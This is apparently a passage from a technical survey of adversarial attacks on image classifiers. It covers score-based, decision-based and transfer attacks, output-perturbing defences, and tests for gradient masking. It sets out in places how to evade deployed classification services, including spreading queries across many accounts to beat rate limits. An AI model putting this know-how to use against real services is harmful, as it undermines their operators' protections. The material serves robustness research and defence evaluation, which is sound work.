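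Chen and colleagues found it essential to use the logarithms of the probabilities in ZOO's loss, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so taking logarithms undoes the softmax unless the smaller probability has been rounded to zero. In single precision, it rounds to zero when the logits differ by more than about 104. If a service rounds its scores to four decimal places, a difference of about 10 is enough.

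Khan and colleagues ran ZOO on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and succeeded in 99% to 100% of attacks. They don't report the distillation temperature. At T = 100, where margins are around 500, single-precision probabilities would have been flat, so either the margins were smaller or the software somehow avoided the zeros. The result shows only that distillation sometimes fails to stop score-based attacks.

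An attacker can also flatten the function by accident. In ZOO, Chen and colleagues at first wrote each pixel as the tanh of an unrestricted number, a common way to keep pixels between black and white. On MNIST, their estimated gradients vanished because tanh is almost flat near both ends, so changing the number barely changed pixels close to pure black or white. They stopped using tanh for MNIST but kept it for CIFAR-10.

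### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid flat scores by not using scores. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and moves it towards the original:

1. Start from random noise that the model puts in a wrong class or, for a targeted attack, from a real image of the target class.
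2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
3. If the model still gives a wrong class, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model still gets it wrong. Otherwise go back.
5. Repeat until steps towards the original no longer succeed.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Close to a smooth boundary, about half of all sideways steps should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the boundary bends too much over that distance, so the attack shortens its steps. If more than half do, it lengthens them.

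The steep sigmoid has no sideways direction, so the attacker takes only the inward steps. Starting at 0.5 and moving a tenth of the way towards 0 each time, the attacker reaches 0.45, 0.405, 0.365 and 0.328, all still in class 1. The next step, to 0.295, crosses into class 0, so the attacker goes back and tries shorter steps, ending just above 0.3, which is the smallest change that works. The flatness of the sigmoid below 0.3 does not affect this search.

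Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on networks with and without defensive distillation, giving it only the predicted label. Plain FGSM failed on the distilled networks. The table shows their results as total ℓ2 lengths for pixel values from 0 to 1, converted from the median squared changes per pixel that they reported.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.68 | 1.81 |
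| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

They describe the two networks' results as fairly similar, which is right for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the distilled network needed a change about 1.5 times as long, though a length of 0.20 is still tiny for a photograph. Carlini and Wagner's logit attack had shown the same pattern, so distillation may make a small real difference on CIFAR-10 that is unrelated to masking. These results are median distances with no fixed limit on the change, so they can't be converted into robust accuracy at a given perturbation size.

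Working from labels alone takes many more queries. On an undefended ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image before it converged. The Carlini–Wagner attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool, a simpler gradient attack, used fewer than fifty in total. The Boundary Attack's final changes to the images were about as small as those from the gradient attacks, and an attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible change can stop much earlier. In one example, an image that the model still classified as a Dalmatian looked clearly like a cat after about 10,000 queries.

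Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities, using only the name each model returned. They found adversarial images for both. Most of these images needed much larger changes than those for the ImageNet networks, and some had slightly visible noise.

### Noisy answers

Random outputs interfere with all these methods, because the attacker can't tell whether a difference between two answers comes from the image or from chance. Khan and colleagues turned this into a defence by adding a little normally distributed noise to a model's output probabilities. Ordinary users hardly notice, because small noise seldom changes which class comes first. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 was enough to block ZOO, even when the attack averaged up to 100 answers to the same query.

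ZOO's tiny step explains much of this. The attack subtracts two noisy numbers and divides by 2h = 0.0002, which turns noise of 0.001 into an error of about 7 in the slope. Averaging 100 answers reduces the error to 0.7, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.07. With a step of 0.02, about five colour levels, the error would be only 0.035 without any averaging. The logarithm in ZOO's loss adds to the error by magnifying noise in small probabilities. Khan and colleagues also tested an NES-based attack on 100 ImageNet images. Its success rate fell from 100% to 73% with a noise variance of 0.0001 and to 2% with a variance of 0.01, so larger noise can stop a more efficient estimator too.

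Random-search attacks such as Square Attack seem to work better. Javeri and colleagues independently tested a similar defence that adds noise to the logits. Within 1,000 queries, Square Attack still fooled the defended CIFAR-10 classifier on 64% of images and a defended ResNet-50 on 84%. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their noise doesn't stop examples transferred from another model, and a white-box attacker overcame it by averaging a few outputs.

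Noise may also explain why SPSA and Square Attack did so much worse against DiffPure than attacks that used exact gradients, because a search that compares single runs can easily reject a good change or keep a bad one.

A failed query attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because the step may have been too short, the scores flat, the answers noisy or the queries too few. Even without these problems, the attack may be weaker than one that uses gradients. Uesato and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA but only 47% under PGD, although SPSA used thousands of samples per step.

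### Bending the scores on purpose

More recent defences do more than add noise. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, adjusts the returned scores so that the loss appears to slope the wrong way. Random logit scaling (RLS), from 2026, multiplies the logits by a random number on each query.

Javeri and colleagues proposed the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) in October 2026. It leaves the classifier alone and changes only the probabilities that the service returns. Let f be the true gap between the top two probabilities and f̃ the gap that the attacker sees. For each query, GCD looks for probabilities that

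minimise ⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩

where the brackets mean the inner product of the two gradients. This is large when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. GCD must keep the same class on top, and the probabilities may change by at most 0.5 in total. The exact problem is circular, since the answer affects the gradients that define it, so GCD solves an approximation that uses the derivatives of the original logits. This adds about 15% to the running time.

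The table shows how often each of five attacks fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier within 1,000 queries per image. Bandit estimates gradients using earlier estimates, SignAttack estimates only their signs, and BruSLe changes a limited number of pixels.

| Attack | No defence | Noise on logits | RLS | AAA | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, ℓ2 | 87.8% | 21.0% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Square, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
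| SignAttack, ℓ∞ | 99.0% | 38.8% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandit, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 47.7% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| BruSLe | 79.8% | 68.6% | 51.8% | 66.8% | 38.6% |

GCD did best in four of the five rows. Its advantage was less clear on an ImageNet vision transformer, where AAA held the ℓ∞ version of Square Attack to 26.7%, compared with 33.8% for GCD. Successful ℓ∞ Square attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier took 11 queries on average with GCD and 112 without it, apparently because the attack on GCD either succeeded almost at once or stopped making progress.

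The theory behind GCD is less solid than these numbers. One theorem gives an upper limit on how far a gradient-estimating attack can be from finishing after a given number of steps, and GCD raises that limit. But a higher limit doesn't prove that the attack is slower. The argument also needs the angle between the true and visible gradients to be more than 90°, so that their inner product is negative. In a sample of ten ImageNet images, the average angle for each image was between 24.5° and 84.4°. At any angle below 90°, a small step along the visible gradient still moves the attack in a useful direction. The other theorem supports GCD better. It implies that for very small random steps, the attacker wrongly accepts or rejects a proposal with a probability of at least the angle divided by 180°. At 50° that is 28% of steps, which would slow a random search but not stop it.

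Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer, both built on Square Attack. One averages ten answers per query and succeeded on 24.0% of images. But GCD always gives the same answer to the same input, so averaging only uses up queries. The other, PendulumAttack, reverses direction when progress stalls, and succeeded on 30.1%. If these were ℓ∞ attacks, both did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, which makes them a poor test of what a determined attacker could do. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) warns that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defence, and that stronger attacks soon broke many defences that their developers had tested only against weak ones.

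The evidence for GCD comes from its own developers. Outsiders have tested AAA. Javeri and colleagues ran PendulumAttack on it and succeeded on 40.5% of images. Their test of RLS is less independent, because one of them also worked on that defence.

GCD does not change the winning class for any input, so it has no effect on label-only attacks. The Boundary Attack, for example, would take exactly the same path with or without it. Every adversarial example for the original classifier still works against the defended service. Javeri and colleagues concentrate on score-based attacks because these usually need fewer queries. The defence also makes the scores less accurate for honest users who need them. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the returned probabilities differed from the true ones by a total of 0.58 on average and by as much as 1.25, both above the intended limit of 0.5.

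### Is a higher cost a defence?

Defences like GCD are meant to make finding an adversarial example take more queries than the attacker can make, not to remove adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues object that a slower attack still succeeds. Uesato and colleagues take a similar view of PixelDefend. They call a model obscure to an attack if it has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find, and they count the heavy computation needed to run PixelDefend's purifier as a form of obscurity.

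This objection seems right for an attacker who has the weights. Nobody limits the number of queries on the attacker's own hardware, computing gets cheaper, and a shortcut such as BPDA can suddenly remove most of the computation an attack needs.

A remote service is different because it can track and restrict queries. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) notes that real systems may limit queries, return only the top few classes or lock out callers who query too often. If a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day, a full run of the Boundary Attack, at 1.2 million queries, would take more than three years. Square Attack on an undefended model would usually finish on the first day, so the limit is of little use by itself if the service also returns accurate scores. If the service distorts its scores or returns only labels, the attacker needs a method that uses many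 more queries, and the limit makes that method slow.

The protection this gives depends on the attacker's goal. The success rates in the table are for an attacker who must get one particular image past the classifier, and an attacker who can choose among many images does better. If each image has a 4.2% chance of success, trying 50 gives a chance of about 88% that at least one succeeds, assuming the images are independent, and takes up to 50,000 queries. Opening a hundred accounts would reduce the time for the Boundary Attack from three years to twelve days. A slow purifier adds less protection than one might expect, because the service must also run it on every query from honest users.

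A developer can reasonably claim that an attack on a service requires a certain number of queries, provided the service enforces a query limit and keeps the model's weights secret. The claim does not cover an attacker who builds an adversarial example on another model and sends the service only the finished image.

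## Attacks transferred from another model

An attacker doesn't need the target's gradient if another model for the same task, called a substitute or surrogate, has a usable one. The attacker follows the substitute's gradient until the substitute misclassifies an image, then submits that image to the target. The target's saturated units or long purifier don't affect this calculation. The attack works only if the target also misclassifies the image, and how often that happens depends heavily on the two models and on how the attacker makes the image.

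### Training a substitute

Sometimes the attacker can download a suitable substitute. Papernot and colleagues considered an attacker who has neither a ready-made model nor a large set of labelled images, and can only ask a remote target for labels. Their attack has six steps:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a design that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
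3. Ask the target to label every input.
4. Train the substitute on these inputs and labels.
5. Make a new input from each existing one, add the new inputs to the set, and return to step 3.
6. After several rounds, run FGSM or another gradient attack on the substitute and send the results to the target.

Step 5 looks for inputs where the substitute's output is changing quickly. If the target gave x the label c, the new input is

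x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

where F_c is the substitute's output for class c and λ is usually 0.1. Choosing new inputs with random noise didn't work, because the substitutes failed to learn from them. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds produced better copies of the target. Papernot and colleagues suggest that steps in a constant direction eventually leave the range of valid pixel values. There may be a simpler reason: a positive λ makes the substitute more confident in the label it already has, which moves the input away from the class boundary, while a negative λ moves it towards the boundary, where a new label is more informative.

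The attacker must know what kind of input the target accepts and which classes it distinguishes, but not its design, weights or training data. Each round doubles the number of inputs, so an attacker who starts with n inputs has made n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. Starting with 100 images, that is 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. If the attacker generates new inputs from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each round after the third, the six-round total falls to 2,000.

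Papernot and colleagues tested a transfer attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier on images they uploaded but didn't reveal its design. They trained a substitute model, starting from 150 other MNIST digits. The substitute was 81.20% accurate, compared with 94.97% for the target, but the target misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on the substitute with ε = 0.3. When they started from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was 67.00% accurate, but the target misclassified 78.72% of the examples made on it.

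A substitute trained on just two labels is enough to attack the steep sigmoid, whose class boundary is at 0.3. The attacker gets the labels of x = 0 and x = 1 and fits an ordinary logistic regression to them. By symmetry, the substitute's boundary is at 0.5, which is badly wrong, but its slope at x = 0 has the right sign, so FGSM still reaches the adversarial example at x = 0.5.

The attack also worked on digit classifiers that Papernot and colleagues trained through Amazon's and Google's online services. The table gives the share of FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 that each service misclassified when the substitute was a neural network and when it was a logistic regression.

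| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The attacks were easier than the rates alone suggest, because both services already misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits and a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 76 of its 255 grey levels. However, the attacker makes these queries only once and can then use the substitute on any number of images, whereas the Boundary Attack starts again for each one.

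### Distilled and adversarially trained targets

Papernot and colleagues next tested whether the attack gets past defences that hide the gradient. They trained MNIST networks with defensive distillation at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Distillation protected the networks from FGSM examples computed from their own gradients, but FGSM examples made on a substitute succeeded at every temperature. Distillation hides the gradient by enlarging the logits, but the labels don't depend on the size of the logits. A substitute trained in the usual way on the distilled network's labels therefore has logits of ordinary size and a gradient that the attacker can use.

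They also trained two MNIST networks on FGSM examples, one with a budget of 0.15 and the other with 0.3. The table compares FGSM using each network's own gradient with FGSM using a substitute's gradient.

| Training budget | Attack budget | Success using the target's gradient | Success using a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
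| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Papernot and colleagues attribute the first network's apparent robustness to gradient masking. They think training on small changes flattens the model's output close to the training images, which removes the local gradient, but that adversarial examples still exist slightly further away. They consider the second network actually more robust, because the transferred examples failed against it too.

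The last two columns support the first conclusion. An attacker with the target's true gradient should do better than one with an imitation, yet on the first network the imitation worked almost four times as often at a budget of 0.3. But both attack budgets were at least twice the training budget, so the 71.25% doesn't show that the network failed to resist changes of up to 0.15.

The evidence for the second network is weaker. Only 1.31% of transferred examples worked at 0.3, but they came from a single-step attack on a substitute that was easy to fool, and single-step training can produce a network that misleads single-step attacks. The network's robustness also fell quickly when perturbations were larger than those used in training. At 0.4, FGSM using the network's own gradient succeeded almost three times as often as the transferred attack, so the transferred attack alone would have overstated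 the network's robustness.

### Why the boundary stays where it was

A defence can hide a model's gradient without changing any of the model's decisions. Rescaling the logits, for example, doesn't change which class scores highest. Distillation also retrains the network, which can move its decision boundary, but the network still learns the same task from the same images.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how close the decision boundaries of different models are. They moved from MNIST test images in the direction of an adversarial example until an undefended network changed its prediction, which took an average ℓ2 distance of 1.64. In the same directions, the boundary of a second undefended network was on average 0.32 from the first network's boundary, and that of an adversarially trained network was 0.63 from it. A change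 of about 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 would therefore typically cross the boundaries of both the first network and the adversarially trained one, and their attack allowed a change of 5. Boundaries were also close in directions unrelated to any attack, and between neural networks and simpler models such as logistic regression.

Tramèr and colleagues infer that defences such as distillation damage the gradient but leave the decision boundary in roughly the same place. They measured this only for adversarial training. A change of 5 is very large for MNIST, and an attacker with a budget of 1.7 would often cross the substitute's boundary without reaching the target's.

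Models could have similar boundaries because they learn similar features, one of several explanations listed in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024). If a feature predicts the label well, most successful models will use it, and an attack that alters it affects every model that does. Tramèr and colleagues proved a version of this, showing that for certain kinds of data, moving an input along the line between the average images of two classes fools any accurate linear classifier. They found that it can also fool more complicated models. An attacker can calculate this direction without a model.

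Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the substitutes' input gradients with those of the target's. FGSM makes the same change on two networks if their gradients have matching signs in every entry. For each of nine substitutes, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that its signs were independent of the target's. The signs agreed most often in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and substitutes with less agreement produced examples that transferred less well. With 10,000 test images, such a test can detect even a weak relationship, so the link between agreement and transfer is more useful than the test result.

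A third explanation is that each image has many adversarial directions, so two models are likely to share some of them. Suppose that moving a distance ε along the gradient raises the loss by A, and that an attack needs only a fraction α of this increase. If the loss is roughly linear, up to 1/α² directions at right angles to one another can each produce the increase needed, or 25 directions when α = 0.2. For two fully connected MNIST networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions on the first network, 25 of which also fooled the second. This figure of 25 is often quoted, but an average of only 2.2 directions transferred between two convolutional networks.

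These explanations are compatible, but none implies that examples must transfer. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) points out that examples would not transfer between models that relied on different robust features. Suppose two pixels each reveal the class perfectly, and one model uses only the first pixel while the other uses only the second. An attack on the first model changes only the first pixel, so it has no effect on the second model. A model can therefore resist transferred examples without being robust. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with a modified version of MNIST, on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, although both kinds were vulnerable to direct attack.

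### When examples fail to transfer

Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on different data. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five MNIST networks on separate sets of 10,000 digits, and at least 49% of the FGSM examples made on any one of them fooled each of the others. The type of model made a bigger difference. Examples made on a logistic regression fooled a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, 91.43% of the time, but examples made on other types of model fooled a neural network at most 38.27% of the time, and in one case only 0.82%. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that examples may transfer easily from model A to model B but not from B to A.

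Attack success varied considerably with the substitute's design in Papernot and colleagues' results, although they say the design has a limited effect. At ε = 0.4, success ranged from 43.48% for a substitute without convolutional layers to 75.74% for one with the target's exact design. The size of the perturbation, ε, mattered more. Examples from one substitute fooled the target 22.35% of the time at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5.

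How the attacker uses the substitute's gradient now matters at least as much as which substitute they choose. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows the share of images that each target misclassified when the substitute was a ResNet-50. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, and ViT is a vision transformer, which has a very different design.

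| Attack on the substitute | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 15.8% |
| I-FGSM (ten small steps) | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM (ten steps with momentum) | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| BPA | 96.9% | 41.4% | 43.9% | 29.4% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

I-FGSM fooled the substitute on 99.6% of images, compared with 49.2% for FGSM, but it transferred worse than FGSM to every target in the table. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the repeated steps exploit details of the substitute's loss surface that other models don't share. MI-FGSM reduces the problem by combining each gradient with those from earlier steps. OPS goes further by using gradients from many transformed and randomly shifted versions of the image. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of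 Adversarial Examples* had already found that an uneven loss surface harms transfer and that averaging nearby gradients helps.

BPA replaces the derivative of each ReLU in the substitute model with that of SiLU, a smoother function, on the backward pass. BPDA uses the same technique, but in BPA the attacker applies it to an undefended model to get a gradient that works better for attacking other models.

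The rates include images that a target would misclassify without any attack, so the column for the adversarially trained network is easy to misread. Even the weakest attacks score close to 40% on this network. Most of that is probably ordinary error, and OPS adds only about 21 percentage points. DRA, an attack that first retrains the substitute, reached 70.8%. The budget is also four times the 4/255 commonly used to test defences on ImageNet.

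Making the target choose a particular wrong class is harder. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* cites a large study in which such targeted examples did not transfer between different network designs. They can now transfer between undefended networks. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the best attack from a ResNet-50 made the vision transformer choose the intended class for 41.5% of images. Against DiffPure and the adversarially trained network, every targeted attack except OPS succeeded less than 3% of the time. OPS succeeded 39.1% of the time against DiffPure and 45.2% against the adversarially trained network, but only 19.7% against the undefended VGG-16. It would be strange for defences to make a model easier to fool, so this result needs replicating.

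### Matching the substitute to the defence

Most transfer studies use only undefended substitutes, which can make a defended target look safer than it is. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks on a total of 181 models. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of models designed to resist adversarial examples. The table shows the average number of percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rates, at budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The defended substitute had middling robustness.

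| Substitute | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Attacks did best when the substitute matched the target. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the strongest attack from an undefended substitute added 4.6 points of error, and the strongest from a defended one added 17.2. The substitute didn't have to be especially robust. When Fenaux and colleagues tried ten defended substitutes of different strengths, they found no consistent relationship between a substitute's own robustness and how well its examples transferred. (They also calculated that a defender who reveals whether a model is defended helps the attacker, but by at most about one percentage point.)

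*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identified the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity as two main factors in transfer. Adversarial training makes the target less vulnerable, so even a well-matched substitute gives the attacker only modest success.

### What a transfer attack can establish

A successful transfer attack proves that the target has adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, even if its gradients explode or vanish. The evaluator only has to check that the target misclassifies the images, and doesn't need to understand the defence. If the transferred attack succeeds more often than a direct attack with the same budget, the target's gradient was probably misleading.

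A failed transfer attack proves much less than a successful one. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed, however well they usually work. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DiffPure kept 91.3% accuracy against I-FGSM but only 11.1% against OPS with the same substitute and budget, so an evaluator who used only I-FGSM would have overestimated DiffPure's robustness.

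If transferred attacks fail, that is some evidence that the defence does more than mask gradients. If it only hid the gradient and left the decision boundary in place, examples that fool many ordinary networks should fool the defended one too. Before drawing this conclusion, an evaluator should confirm that the examples fool undefended networks of several designs at the same perturbation budget, because otherwise the examples may just have been weak. If they do fool those networks, the defended model's boundary probably differs from those of ordinary networks, but attacks made on defended substitutes or on the model itself may still find examples that cross it.

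## Telling hidden gradients from real robustness

When an attack fails, the model may be robust at that perturbation budget, or the attack may have been too weak. Athalye and colleagues list five patterns of results that point to a weak attack. In each, an attack with more information or more freedom does no better than one with less. They caution that the list may not cover every case of gradient masking, and each pattern can appear even when the attack is not weak.

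### Five warning signs

One warning sign of masked gradients is that single-step attacks beat iterative ones. PGD can use the same gradient as FGSM and then adjust the image over further steps, so it should fool the model at least as often. If it doesn't, it has probably got stuck. Mahmood and colleagues saw this on one version of their ResNet-20 ballot classifier. With a budget large enough to replace the whole image, FGSM reduced accuracy to 0%, but none of three iterative attacks did. The comparison doesn't reveal masking when the gradient is exactly zero, because FGSM and PGD then both return the original image. PGD can also lose to FGSM without any masking if it is badly configured. Ten steps of 0.001 move a pixel by at most 0.01, so FGSM may do better at a budget of 0.03.

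An attack with unlimited distortion should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. On another ballot classifier, MI-FGSM still left 16% accuracy with no limit on distortion. Such a failure proves that the attack is faulty, but the accuracy it measures at a small budget may still be right, as it probably was for the ballot classifier trained only on clear bubbles. The test can also miss masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a classifier that combines predictions from many noisy copies of an image. The classifier's developers had started from a blank image, aimed an unlimited attack at a class such as "cat", and obtained a picture with cat-like features. The gradient clearly guided the attack over long distances, but it was badly masked at a budget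 of 8/255.

A larger budget should also make an attack more successful, because it allows every change that a smaller one allows. Checking for this increase does not reveal the problem on the steep sigmoid, whose boundary is at 0.3. PGD from a single random start succeeds 25% of the time at a budget of 0.4, 30% at 0.5 and 40% at 1. The success rate rises as expected, even though the gradient is zero over most of the interval and the input is vulnerable at all three budgets. A flat curve can also reflect real robustness. The exact calculation for Wong and colleagues' MNIST network proves that no attack could lower its accuracy by more than 2.5 percentage points between budgets of 0 and 0.1.

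Random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest checking this with 100,000 or more random points within the budget ε. The test works well on the steep sigmoid, where a fifth of the allowed points are adversarial, but rarely on images. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size w, a gradient attack changes the output by 3,072εw, while a random point typically changes it by only about 32εw. Even if a tenth of the gradient attack's change is enough to fool the classifier, a random point succeeds less than once in 10^20 tries. Randomised defences also cause false alarms. If a model misreads an unaltered image once in a thousand runs, 100,000 random points will produce about a hundred errors unrelated to the changes to the image.

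The remaining sign of hidden gradients is that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the white-box attack in its original evaluation. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%. BPDA reduced it to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding.

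In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) suspect a mixture of masking and real robustness when white-box accuracy is high and black-box accuracy is fair. But a difference in scoring can look like masking. Some transfer studies count images that the target would misclassify without any attack, which makes the transferred attack look stronger than a white-box attack scored only on images that the target normally classifies correctly.

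### When the query attack is too weak

Many evaluators now run a query attack, see that it does worse than PGD, and conclude that the gradients are reliable. That conclusion is justified only if the query attack was strong enough to expose a problem.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, applied this test to classifiers that are not neural networks. A kernel machine compares an input x with every training example x_i and adds up the results:

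f(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i)

The kernel K measures similarity and gets smaller with distance. Training sets the weights α_i. A random feature classifier approximates this sum with thousands of waves of random frequency, which makes it faster on large datasets. The table gives robust accuracy on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. "Laplacian" and "Gaussian" are two kernels.

| Model | PGD, 8/255 | SPSA, 8/255 | PGD, 40/255 | SPSA, 40/255 |
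|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel ridge regression | 86.67% | 89.73% | 13.52% | 61.42% |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 82.89% | 88.32% | 11.37% | 69.24% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 82.99% | 90.10% | 3.89% | 58.86% |
| Laplacian random features | 84.62% | 30.12% | 71.15% | 8.07% |

SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except the Laplacian random feature classifier, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that only this type masks its gradients. They attribute the masking to the random frequencies, which come from a distribution that produces some extremely large values. These large frequencies make the exact derivative reflect mostly tiny, fast ripples, as in Metz and colleagues' example of a rippled bowl. SPSA ignores the fastest ripples because it compares points that are farther apart. The budget test would have been much less clear, because accuracy under PGD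 fell steadily from 87.22% to 59.37% as the budget rose from 1/255 to 55/255.

The evidence for the other models is weaker than Yadav and colleagues suggest. Their SPSA averaged 16 random directions per step, or 32 for some models, whereas Uesato and colleagues used up to 8,192. For a 784-pixel image with derivatives of equal size, 16 directions estimate the sign of the derivative correctly for about 56% of pixels. At 40/255, SPSA left the Laplacian support vector machine with 69% accuracy, although PGD had already shown that its true accuracy under attack was at most 11%. An attack this weak can reveal only severe masking. Its finite-difference step was also never longer than 0.001, a quarter of a colour level, so it would have found no slope on the flat part of the steep sigmoid either.

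Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, draw a similar conclusion from even less evidence. Their malware detector rounds its input features more coarsely when it is uncertain, and rounding is a standard way to shatter a gradient. Square Attack evaded the detector 24.3% of the time with at most 5,000 queries, and a label-only attack evaded it 18.7% of the time with at most 3,000. Gradient attacks succeeded 31.2% to 37.2% of the time. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi take the consistency of these results as a sign of genuine robustness, but an attack limited to so few queries would probably do worse than PGD whether or not the gradients were masked. Their adaptive attack, which combined BPDA with averaging, was probably weak, since it succeeded 31.5% of the time while ordinary PGD reached 35.2%.

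### Measuring the gradient

An evaluator can also inspect the gradient directly, most simply by measuring the share of entries that are exactly zero. Brendel and Bethge used this measurement to show that saturated networks had stopped FGSM through rounding. A high share is a good reason to distrust the attack, but it doesn't show that the model is vulnerable. For example, sigmoid(1000(x − 3)) has its boundary at 3, while the earlier steep sigmoid has its boundary at 0.3. Both have a computed gradient of zero at x = 0, but with a budget of 0.5, only the earlier one has adversarial examples.

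The gradient's length, or norm, is no more conclusive. A short gradient may mean that the output is insensitive to the input, and PGD doesn't use the length anyway. A gradient of ordinary length can still point in a useless direction, as in the network trained on Step-LL examples, where it was longer than in an undefended network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes several metrics for the degree of masking that take little computation. The aim is to find one that can be used as routinely as validation accuracy is for overfitting. But no measurement taken only near an image can distinguish the two steep sigmoids.

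A more demanding check compares the computed derivative with a finite difference. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, used it to argue that their defence doesn't mask gradients. DRIFT passes each image through small filters, chosen at random from a set of four, before an ordinary classifier. Training pushes the gradients through different filters to point in different directions, so that a change that works against one filter is less likely to work against another. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, they drew random directions v of Euclidean length 1 and measured

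mismatch = | v · ∇ₓL − ( L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ) / 2η |

for three step lengths η. The median gradient norm was 1.67, and the median mismatch was 0.0056 for η = 0.01, 0.0077 for η = 0.001 and 0.0048 for η = 0.0001. Guesmi and Shafique consider these mismatches small and conclude that the gradients are informative.

The mismatches are small in absolute terms, but they are at least as large as the slopes being measured. A standard input to this transformer has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the slope along it is typically about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. If the true gradient is about as long as the computed one, replacing the computed gradient with zeros would give a typical mismatch of 0.004, which is smaller than all three reported medians.

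The steps are also too short. Spread over the whole image, a step of 0.01 changes each value by less than a hundredth of a colour level. An attack with a budget of 4/255 can move the image about 600 times as far. Over very short distances, a correctly computed derivative should match the finite difference even on a staircase, where both are zero. It is more useful to compare them over distances an attacker can use, where a finite difference can reveal a slope that the derivative misses, as it did on the steep sigmoid. A better check would step along the gradient, where the slope should be 1.67, try steps up to the full budget, and report the error as a percentage.

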